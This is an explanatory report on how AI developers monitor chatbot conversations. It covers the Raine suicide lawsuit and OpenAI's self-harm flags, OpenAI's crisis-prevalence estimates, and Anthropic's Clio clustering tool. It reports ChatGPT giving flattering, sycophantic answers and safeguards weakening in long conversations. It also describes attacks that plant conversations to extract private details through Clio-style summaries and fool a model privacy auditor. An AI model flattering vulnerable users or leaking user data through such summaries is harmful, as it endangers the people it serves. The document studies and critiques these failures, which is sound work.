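### The flags in Adam Raine's conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of talking to ChatGPT about it. His parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that the company's automatic systems had detected the danger but that this led to no action. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that 377 messages fell within OpenAI's category of self-harm content.

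Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, a later version of the lawsuit by the Raine family's law firm, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image for self-harm, among other categories. Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 scored above 50% and 23 scored above 90%. The system flagged two or three messages a week in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April. By March, Adam was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, and its memory feature had recorded his age. The family says OpenAI could have stopped these conversations or sent them to a human reviewer, and did neither.

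If the figures are right, the rise from week to week was a clearer warning than most of the individual scores. A reviewer who read all 377 messages in order would have seen a boy getting steadily worse, but a company that passed on only messages scoring above 90% would have shown the reviewer 23 of them.

The last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0%, according to the complaint. Because the system failed to detect the danger, a better-staffed review queue would not have helped. The family argues that months of earlier messages made the photograph's meaning clear, and that OpenAI had the technology to analyze whole conversations. They write that this analysis "would have revealed" the warning signs, which implies that OpenAI didn't run it.

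The lawyers do not explain in the complaint how they got the scores. OpenAI also offers its moderation tool to outside software developers, so the lawyers could have run Adam's messages through it after his death. If they did, the scores would be evidence of what OpenAI could have detected, but they would not establish the family's allegation that the company's records contained 377 flags while he was alive.

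In a court filing on November 25, 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility for the death, calling it a tragedy but saying that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. Even if OpenAI is right about the cause, that does not settle whether anyone at the company was supposed to see the flags.

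On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post, which the complaint quotes, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that it should not. Briefly's summary of the post, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, adds that OpenAI's classifier sometimes scored content as less severe than it was. OpenAI also said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

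The case has moved slowly, and the account of the flags remains an allegation. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the case with 11 other lawsuits over ChatGPT so that one judge could manage them together. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. In August, the new judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Four more families or individuals sued on October 14, and their lawyers expect those suits to join the rest. Eight states filed their own suits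 the same day, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes as accusing the company of making unfounded claims of safety.

### What OpenAI measured in October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on October 27, estimated how many of the company's users showed signs of a crisis. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had released an update meant to help ChatGPT's default model recognize and support people in distress, according to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

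| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages | Number of people, if 800 million use ChatGPT each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The percentages come from OpenAI. The *Times* calculated the 560,000 from ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, and the same arithmetic gives the other two numbers. Some people showed more than one kind of sign, so the rows can't be added up. The share of users in at least one of the three groups could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%.

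For each category, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, describing the properties of such conversations and what makes an answer good or bad. The mental health taxonomy covers both severe symptoms, such as psychosis and mania, and milder ones, such as an isolated delusion, but the published rate covers only possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI left out depression because its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute cases. It defined unhealthy emotional reliance as a possible exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

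The two suicide rates use different definitions. A user counts toward the 0.15% only if a conversation includes *explicit* indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. A message counts toward the 0.05% if it contains explicit or *implicit* indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a user only hints at suicide, their messages therefore count toward the message rate, but they don't count toward the user rate.

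For psychosis and mania, the two rates use the same definition, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how many messages showing signs of these conditions each affected user sends. If the average user sent 70 messages a week (an invented figure), affected users would have sent about ten such messages each. If they also sent 70 messages in total, the other 60 or so would have looked ordinary, and heavy users would have sent many more ordinary messages.

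OpenAI did not explain how it chose the conversations, how many it examined, or whether people or software labeled them. The *Times* says only that Heidecke's team analyzed a statistical sample. Without the sample size, nobody outside the company can calculate the margin of error. In a random sample of 10,000 users, a rate of 0.07% means seven people, and chance alone could easily make that three or 12. A sample of a million would give a much more precise estimate.

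If the rate was similar in the spring, a sample of just 10,000 users would have been enough to discover the problem, with a more than 99.9% chance of containing at least one case. A few employees could not read a week of conversations from that many people, but they could screen them with an AI judge, so the main obstacle was that OpenAI had not decided to look for distress.

### How far the clinicians agreed

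More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with this work by writing ideal answers, advising on the approach and rating the answers of different models. OpenAI reports that they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's answer was desirable. It gave no figure for how often two of them would agree that a user showed signs of mania.

Agreement of 71% is also hard to interpret by itself, because two clinicians rating answers at random would sometimes agree, and how often depends on how many answers they call undesirable. If each called half of the answers undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time. If each called only one in five undesirable, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and 71% would be hardly better than chance. OpenAI's post doesn't say what share of the answers clinicians rated undesirable.

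The post has more evidence about the answers than about the users. Clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on more than 1,800 answers from difficult conversations. They found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. In real use, OpenAI estimated that undesired answers fell by 65% in the first two categories and by about 80% in the third, compared with the August 15 version of GPT-5. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so a fall of 65% could mean from 20% of answers to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

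On an automated test of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model complied with OpenAI's policy 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI chose conversations in which the model was likely to fail, so it cautions that errors are far more common on this test than in ordinary use. The test is useful for comparing two models, but its results can't be combined with the prevalence figures to estimate how many people in crisis got a bad answer.

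### How small errors distort a rare rate

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably. It explained in a footnote that its system, like a test for a rare disease, has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

Suppose a classifier decides which users show signs of psychosis or mania. As before, *p* is the true prevalence, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of unaffected users whom the classifier wrongly flags. It will then flag this share of all users:

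measured rate = *pr* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Solving for the true prevalence gives

*p* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

If the measured rate is 0.07%, the true rate depends heavily on two error rates that OpenAI hasn't published, so this table uses assumed values for them.

| Unaffected users wrongly flagged | Recall | True prevalence among users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.14% | 1.12 million |
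| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.075% | 600,000 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.025% | 200,000 |
| 7 in 10,000 | Any | 0% | 0 |

The last row can't be right, because the *Times* found real cases. But a classifier that correctly labels 99.95% of unaffected users could still make the problem look almost three times as large as it is, and one that misses half of the real cases could make it look half as large.

Rates per user are especially prone to error, because each user has many chances to set off a false alarm. Suppose the classifier scores single messages and wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has about a 0.1% chance of at least one false flag, which is more than the 0.07% rate that OpenAI reported. Heavier users have a higher chance, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that heavy use is associated with psychosis.

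The Raine complaint cites OpenAI's documentation for the claim that the company's moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. If accuracy means the share of all messages that the tool sorts correctly, a tool that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.95%, because signs of suicidal thoughts appear in only 0.05% of messages.

OpenAI could correct for false alarms with fairly little work. If clinicians read the conversations of 1,000 flagged users and found real signs in 600 of them, the company would know that about 60% of its flags were correct and could reduce its estimate to match. Correcting for missed cases takes much more work, because they are scattered among hundreds of millions of other users. OpenAI may have done some of this before publishing, but a reader can't tell without the error rates.

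### Objections to the figures

The rates cover a period after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and the post has no comparable figure for the spring, when the company wasn't searching for such conversations. So the rates can't show whether crises became more common with the sycophantic updates or less common afterwards. OpenAI could apply its taxonomies to old conversations, but chats that users deleted are mostly gone, and people who came out of a delusion may have been especially likely to delete theirs. OpenAI also warned that future figures may not be comparable with these, because its tools will change. It could reduce that problem by rescoring the same sample with each new version of the tools.

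OpenAI's rates also depend on what it chose to count. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking, which would be 40 to 120 million of ChatGPT's weekly users. The comparison is less damaging to OpenAI than it looks, because the professionals' figure covers everyone whom a flattering chatbot might harm, while OpenAI counted only people who showed signs of a psychiatric emergency in a given week.

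OpenAI's definitions could make the rates too high or too low. Because they include "possible" signs, they may take in a novelist writing a manic character or a woman describing her brother's paranoia. They also miss anyone who hides their distress, since they cover only what people type. OpenAI says that outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions and that it will keep refining them. That is a reasonable defense, but it doesn't show how much the rates would change under different definitions.

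Crises that build slowly are another difficulty, as the 0% score for Adam Raine's photograph illustrates. Nina Vasan, who directed the Stanford lab that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, told the *Times* that GPT-5 still could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. In 2026, OpenAI described new work on recognizing risks that become clear only from signs spread across many messages. It tested "safety summaries" for this purpose, so far for self-harm and harm to others. The company's internal tests found that users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. This suggests that the safeguard doesn't annoy ordinary users, but it doesn't update the measured rates of distress.

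Nobody outside OpenAI could check the October rates from the post alone. The clinicians came from outside, but OpenAI recruited them and chose their tasks, and the agreement it reported was about the quality of answers. Outsiders have tested the models, which requires only access to them. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that GPT-5 did significantly better than its predecessor in simulated mental health crises, but still faltered when a user described feeling addicted to chatbots. Checking a prevalence figure requires the conversations themselves, which are about as private as any data OpenAI has. The lawsuits may force OpenAI to disclose some of this data, because each side can demand relevant records from the other.

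Whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress is the hardest question to answer, because the logs contain no comparison group of similar people who never used it. OpenAI wrote that mental health symptoms exist in every human society, so a service with a growing number of users will have some conversations like these whatever it does. That is true, and the estimate of 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania is therefore not a count of people ChatGPT made ill. But ChatGPT may also have made some of them much worse.

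OpenAI could have got part of the answer from the A/B test it ran before the April update, by counting signs of distress as well as users' ratings and return visits. To distinguish a rate of 0.07% in one group from 0.10% in the other, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, it would have needed about 150,000 users in each group, a small number for a service with 500 million weekly users. Even if the rates had differed, one version might only have made people more willing to write about problems they already had, and ruling that out would require asking them.

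### The OpenAI and MIT study

OpenAI had already tried asking users. In May 2024 it demonstrated a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT, which sighed, paused for breath and flirted. Early outside testers said "thank you" to the chatbot more often, and "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI's safety researchers wanted to know how such a voice would affect people, so they worked with an MIT team that studied how people interact with computers.

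That fall, the researchers analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people for a month-long trial of daily ChatGPT use. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment, and one researcher described the work to the *Times* as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find."

Voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Their conversations had more emotional content and sometimes included pet names and discussions of whether the AI was conscious.

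OpenAI could have learned from the logs alone who used ChatGPT for hours and who gave it a pet name, but not how those people were doing otherwise, because a user who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it. The survey and the trial provided that information. The trial also let the researchers compare voice with text among people recruited for that purpose, instead of among users who had chosen one or the other.

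The finding about heavy users is weaker evidence of causation, because people who were already lonely may have talked to ChatGPT more. To find out whether heavy use was the cause, researchers would have to assign some people to use it less and see whether they fared better.

The trial was also far too small to study the crises that OpenAI counted a year later. At a rate of 0.07%, fewer than one of its 981 participants would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Only the logs cover enough people to find many such cases, and a developer needs software to find them without having employees read millions of private conversations.

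## Clio: finding patterns in conversations without exposing individual users

OpenAI missed its users' crises in early 2025 partly because its investigators were looking for other things. In December 2024, Anthropic had introduced Clio ("Claude insights and observations"), a tool meant to help analysts notice problems that nobody thought to look for. Clio groups conversations by what they have in common and describes each group. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, though papers about it still use the old name.

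### From conversations to clusters

Suppose an analyst gives Clio 100,000 conversations. In 120 of them, someone who feels well wants to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and one of these people is the man with the blood-pressure tablets. The table shows what happens to this group and four others if Clio hides any group with fewer than 50 conversations or 25 accounts. All five groups are invented.

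| Invented group | Conversations | Accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects of common medicines | 600 | 540 | The analyst sees it |
| Stopping a prescribed medicine | 120 | 110 | The analyst sees it |
| Work schedules at one named hospital | 70 | 60 | The privacy audit removes it |
| Fake reviews of a kitchen gadget | 300 | 3 | Clio drops it for having too few accounts |
| Stopping a drug for a rare disease | 8 | 7 | Clio drops it for having too few conversations |

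Clio first uses a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in 2024) to read each conversation and answer a set of questions about it. Anthropic calls the answers facets. One facet is the user's overall request, which the model must state in at most two sentences, without names, places or other proper nouns. If the man wrote, "I'm Walter Finch from Ashby, I feel great and I want to come off my blood-pressure tablets," the model might write that the user asked for a plan to stop taking blood-pressure medication.

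That summary leaves out Claude's reply, so it would be the same if Claude had told him to see his doctor first. An analyst looking for sycophancy has to add a question about the reply, such as whether Claude pushed back at any point.

An embedding model then turns each summary into a vector of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so "stop taking blood-pressure medication" ends up near "quit cholesterol pills" even though they share no words.

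An algorithm called *k*-means sorts the vectors into *k* clusters. It begins with *k* points as centers, assigns each vector to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. This tends to reduce the total squared distance between the vectors and their centers,

Σᵢ ‖*e*ᵢ − *c*(*i*)‖²,

where *e*ᵢ is the vector for conversation *i* and *c*(*i*) is the center of its cluster. The analyst chooses *k*. With *k* = 1,000, the average cluster in this example has 100 conversations. Anthropic keeps its own values secret, because someone who knew them could work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed.

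Every vector has to go into some cluster. The eight conversations about the rare disease form their own cluster only if a center ends up near them. Otherwise they join the 120 conversations about stopping other medicines, and a reader of that cluster's description would not know they were there.

Next, a larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024) reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from each cluster and the 50 closest summaries from outside that cluster. It then writes a two-sentence description of the cluster and a name of at most ten words, such as "Plan how to stop taking prescribed medication." The outside summaries help it avoid a vague name like "Ask about medicines," which would also fit a cluster about side effects.

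Clio then drops the clusters that fall below its minimums. The gadget cluster is large, but only three accounts produced it, so its description might reveal what those three people were doing.

In the privacy audit, a model rates each remaining description from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 means the description could identify an individual, 2 means it could identify a particular organization or community, and 5 means it identifies nobody. Clio removes clusters rated 1 or 2. The models that wrote the summaries and the description should already have left out the hospital's name, so the audit is meant to catch cases where both failed.

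Thousands of clusters are still too many to read in a list, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It groups similar clusters into neighborhoods of about 40, and a model proposes broader categories for each neighborhood. The model then merges duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to the best one and renames each category to fit its contents. The medication cluster might go under "Give advice about medicines," within the broader category "Answer health questions." The analyst can browse the result as a tree or a map, and color the map by another facet, such as language.

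Anthropic estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices: $45 for the small model to read the conversations, $3.75 to name the clusters, and six cents to build the hierarchy. By the end of 2024, a large developer could easily afford to have software read its conversations, but it still needed people to look through the clusters and follow up on them.

### How accurate the clusters are

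Anthropic checked the steps separately and then together. Staff compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the model left some topics out and tended to keep the more harmful ones. Staff also reviewed 5,904 assignments to clusters and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

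Anthropic tested the whole process on conversations whose topics it already knew. Staff chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and Claude divided each into narrower ones. Claude then wrote users' messages in varying lengths and tones, and answered them. This produced 19,476 conversations, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered them without the list of topics, then used the list to assign each cluster to one of the 20 broad topics. This put 94% of the conversations under the correct topic, compared with 5% for random guessing.

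Clio sorted a second set of 19,488 invented conversations about 18 harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, with 84% accuracy. Anthropic thinks Claude's tendency to avoid such topics affected the sorting and the quality of the conversations. Some topics, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, also overlapped.

Accuracy varied little by language, from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian. These figures cover only the ordinary topics, so they don't show whether Clio recognizes harmful conversations as well in Georgian as in English.

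The test was also easier than real use. Each topic had nearly 1,000 conversations, a model from the same family as Clio's had written them, and Clio was given the correct headings for the final step. When it had to invent its own headings, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. The 94% result is good evidence that Clio can sort common subjects, but not much evidence that it would notice a new harm with only eight cases.

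The published accuracy also applies only to questions about a conversation's topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the original paper did not validate questions about Claude's behavior or the user's emotions. An analyst would need such a question to find out whether Claude had flattered the man with the tablets.

If an analyst asks what Claude did badly in each conversation and provides no option for "nothing," the model will find a fault every time. The instructions for naming categories also slightly favor clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior, which helps analysts notice real harms but makes ordinary conversations sound worse. The model may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement "uncritical sycophancy."

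Anthropic advises researchers not to measure how common a harm is by the size of its cluster. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and one behavior may be split among several of them. Clio also puts each conversation in a single cluster, though about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic. To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends asking a question with fixed answers about each conversation and counting the answers, then using the clusters to learn what the cases in each category are like.

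### Looking for misuse

Anthropic says that when it uses Clio to investigate misuse, it omits the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, and can link the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorized staff can see these results. In the invented example, the investigators would see the cluster of fake reviews and could find the three accounts behind it.

Clio can reveal abuse that nobody would notice in one conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt to start sexual role-play. Clio also flagged several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Staff reviewed the suspicious clusters and removed the accounts in all three cases. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts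 for appearing in a suspicious cluster, since some of their users may have done nothing wrong.

Anthropic says several of these schemes varied their wording enough to evade a search for identical text. Clio could plausibly have found them anyway, because it compares meanings, but Anthropic is the only source for these cases. The company hasn't said how many accounts it removed, how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, or whether its other systems had already flagged the same accounts.

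Anthropic also uses Clio when it expects surprises. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer's desktop, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude used this ability. Anthropic says the results helped it improve its safeguards and act against some accounts, but it doesn't describe any harm it discovered with Clio.

The account of the 2024 US elections is more specific. A model first classified each conversation as related or unrelated to US politics or voting, and Clio clustered the related ones. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Staff looked more closely at a few others and removed some accounts, mostly for producing campaign material. Anthropic's policies already banned this, so the election finding described in most detail was an expected kind of misuse.

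The strongest published evidence comes from a comparison with Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning 500,000 conversations were on a scale of 1 to 5. Anthropic then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the two methods broadly agreed. Some disagreements came from the classifier errors already mentioned, such as those over résumés and translations. Others were less clear-cut. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

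Anthropic published the scoring prompt, sample size and dates for this comparison, but not the conversations. It treated Claude's score as the correct answer, which is a fairly strong assumption. In a check of 200 conversations, Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human reviewers' scores, so they were often close but not interchangeable. When the score and the classifier disagree, someone has to read examples to learn which is wrong. A conversation the classifiers missed may also have done no harm, because Claude may have refused the request.

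### How private the descriptions are

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, its employees see only the aggregate results. To check whether these results contained private information, the company ran the privacy auditor at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, the ratings that count as a privacy failure. Among the first summaries, the share was about 1.5%. Almost all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

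Anthropic describes the sample as 5,000 conversations in one place in the paper and 25,000 in another, and doesn't say how many clusters they formed. At 100 conversations per cluster, the size Anthropic used to estimate costs, 5,000 conversations would form 50 clusters and 25,000 would form 250. Finding no failures among 50 clusters is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. With 250 clusters, the limit would be about 1.2%.

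The auditor was right about 98% of the time on a separate test of 1,237 descriptions. Anthropic had inserted fictional private details, such as names and addresses, into roughly half of them. That is a good result for details that are private in themselves, but others identify a person only to a reader who already knows something about them.

The minimum cluster size has a similar weakness. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares it loosely to *k*-anonymity, an older rule under which nobody can tell a person in a dataset apart from at least *k* − 1 others. Data that meets this rule can still reveal what the people in a group have in common. If all 50 people in a cluster asked about bankruptcy, anyone who knows that a neighbor is in the cluster learns that the neighbor did too. A minimum also protects people less if one person controls most of the accounts in the cluster.

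Instructing a model to leave out names also does not guarantee that it will. Models differ in how well they follow the instruction, and Liu and colleagues point out that a later version of the same model may behave differently. Anthropic relies on several imperfect protections, hoping that they will rarely all fail at once, and offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

### Two attempts to make summaries leak

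*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested what happens when a system has too few of these protections. It used 3,000 invented conversations on 24 topics. Each had a 60% chance of containing a "canary," a planted string such as a fake email address or phone number. Software clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting an example. Mehta then searched the descriptions for the planted strings.

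The descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained canaries (96.2%) leaked at least one. Only 51 of the 1,835 canaries (2.8%) leaked, because each description quoted only a little of its cluster. After Mehta hid clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and removed strings that looked like contact details or canaries, no canaries leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

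The benchmark doesn't test Clio, which writes new descriptions instead of quoting users. The 96.2% result mainly shows that quoting people reveals what they wrote. The defense's perfect result is also limited evidence that it works, because the filter included patterns for the canaries themselves and Mehta counted only exact copies. A description of "the developer from Palo Alto" who announced a startup on a certain date would have passed. Mehta also applied the minimum and the filter together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

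Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked Clio's design more directly. They used a copy they had built from the published prompts, not Anthropic's live system. They added invented medical chats, one at a time, to 1,000 public chatbot conversations. Their attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, could plant conversations in the data, and tried to learn the patient's disease from the cluster descriptions.

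When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker could confidently extract the disease from 17 of 100 such chats, and was right every time. Guesses based on the patient's known details, made for the same number of chats, were right about 24% of the time. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from a copy that ran on Qwen models, which Clio's prompts weren't designed for.

The attack worked less often on larger datasets. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack revealed the disease in 26% of targeted chats with a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Real runs can be even larger, and the targets were invented, so these percentages don't estimate the danger to an ordinary Claude user. Annamalai and colleagues argue that exposing even a few patients is a serious breach, which is reasonable when every user has been promised privacy.

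The privacy audit results are more worrying. The attack had extracted a disease from 163 clusters across four families of models, and the auditor marked none of them as a privacy failure. It gave more than half of them the best possible rating. Using a more capable model as the auditor did not help. The auditor's explanations mentioned that there were no names and that age and gender are common information. A stranger could not identify a 47-year-old man from a description of his cough and lung cancer, but a colleague who knows his age and has heard the cough might. An auditor that reads only the description cannot check what the colleague knows.

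### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic told the researchers that it was considering better filters and tighter restrictions on access. In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic called planted conversations a possible attack, but one "far out of proportion to the reward." An outsider would not know a study's question or dates in advance. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, then get past automatic checks and staff who read every cluster description before its release.

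Sampling makes the attack harder. In a hypothetical study that draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, each has a 0.25% chance of selection. The attacker would have to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would almost certainly be left out. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that malicious users reportedly already send AI services huge numbers of conversations.

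Anthropic also gave the descriptions it planned to publish to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify a user. They could not identify anyone, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project because its description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. The test is better evidence than Anthropic's own audit because outsiders were trying to break the protection. But the researchers worked from finished descriptions, so the test doesn't rule out an attack that begins before the analysis.

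### What differential privacy would add

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can influence what a developer publishes. Suppose *x* and *x*′ are two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. An analysis *M* is differentially private if, for every set *E* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

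A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a small extra allowance. Apart from δ, adding the man's conversation can make a given result at most about 4% more likely at ε = 0.04, and at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1. At ε = 25, the factor is about 72 billion, which is hardly a limit. The guarantee holds no matter what an attacker already knows or has planted in the data.

Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise. For example, a system can add noise with an average size of 1/ε to the number of conversations in a cluster before publishing it. If ε is 0.04, the published number will be wrong by 25 on average. An error of that size makes little difference to a count of 600 conversations about side effects, but readers couldn't distinguish the count of eight about the rare disease from zero.

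Adding noise to a sentence is harder, and Anthropic says that Clio's detailed descriptions make a formal guarantee difficult. Urania, a system from Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, avoids this problem. It turns conversations into vectors much as Clio does, but groups them with a differentially private version of *k*-means that reveals only the centers of the clusters. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that then appear too small. A model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent words. A model then writes the cluster's description from those words alone.

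The final model never receives a conversation or a summary of one, so a planted instruction cannot make it reveal a private detail. The total privacy loss is the sum of the losses from finding the centers (ε₁), estimating the sizes (ε₂) and counting the keywords (ε₃). Liu and colleagues prove this without assuming that any language model follows its instructions.

The descriptions lose detail in exchange. The cluster about stopping medicines might produce the keywords "medication," "blood pressure" and "dosage." The keywords would show that these people felt well and had not asked a doctor only if the list contained words for it and the model chose them often enough. Urania can build its list privately from the conversations, but the list is unlikely to include a word that very few people use.

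It is unclear how much differential privacy reduces the quality of the results. Google's researchers report that evaluators preferred some of Urania's descriptions to those from a version without differential privacy, while Annamalai and colleagues cite the same work as evidence of a substantial loss in the range of topics covered. Both can be true if Urania describes common topics clearly but leaves out uncommon ones.

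Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania and found that even very weak privacy settings made the stolen answers less reliable. With Claude models, the share of the attacker's answers that were correct fell from 100% on Clio to 65% on Urania at ε = 50 and 48% at ε = 25. One of the three researchers, Peter Kairouz, also helped develop Urania, but the mathematical argument for Urania's privacy guarantee doesn't depend on this test. The researchers note that the guarantee covers single conversations, so someone who discusses the same illness in 30 conversations has less protection.

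By late 2026, Google was using Urania on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini. It reported about 800 clusters under a total ε of at most 0.04, far stricter than the settings in the attack, and excluded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. Nobody looked at the images or read individual prompts. The study covers topics such as marketing and viral trends, so it shows that the method can describe common uses of a large service but doesn't show whether it can find abuse. Other researchers are working on alternatives. *SHIP* (2026), which calls Urania a differentially private version of Clio, compares several such methods.

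### Harms below the minimum

A stricter privacy rule makes rare harms harder to find. In a sample of 250,000 conversations with a minimum cluster size of 50, a harm must occur in at least 1 in 5,000 conversations to form a visible cluster. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages. A harm that occurred in 0.01% of conversations would appear about 25 times in this sample, and Clio would hide those conversations even if it grouped all 25 in one cluster.

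A larger sample would help with this harm. Half a million conversations should contain about 50 cases, and Clio could process the whole sample for less than $250 at 2024 prices. The same approach fails if a harm has only eight victims across the whole service, or if the cases are so different that Clio puts them in different clusters.

Differential privacy quantifies the conflict. Ignoring δ, a group of *m* conversations can make any result at most *e*^(*m*ε) times as likely. At ε = 0.04, the eight conversations about the rare disease can make a warning at most 38% more likely. The 120 about stopping other medicines could make it up to about 120 times as likely. No algorithm could reliably reveal the eight while keeping the same guarantee, because the guarantee is that so few conversations will hardly affect the result.

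In Mehta's benchmark, requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster removed 41% of the clusters but only about 7% of the planted canaries. Because the canaries were scattered at random, the removed clusters probably contained about the same share of the conversations. A developer that hides small clusters can therefore miss many topics while keeping nearly all its data.

Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially for future studies with outside researchers, because the Imperial College team linked one cluster to an open-source project. It also merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so their conversations may still be included under a broader description. Neither practice helps someone looking for a few serious cases, and according to the original paper, Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

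Safety runs without minimums avoid part of this problem. Anthropic says it drops the minimums so that it can identify and act against accounts that violate its policies. If Claude gave the eight patients dangerous advice, they might be too few to appear in a research run, and a search for misuse might miss them because they have violated no policy. To look for the model's own mistakes, the company would have to run Clio without minimums for that purpose and give some employees access to the conversations of users who had done nothing wrong.

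### Clio in 2026

Anthropic still uses Clio for both research and safety. When a research run uncovers a kind of misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregate results to its Safeguards team. Clio's clusters also help Anthropic design new tests. It used them to generate 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in its test of Claude Mythos Preview's preferences.

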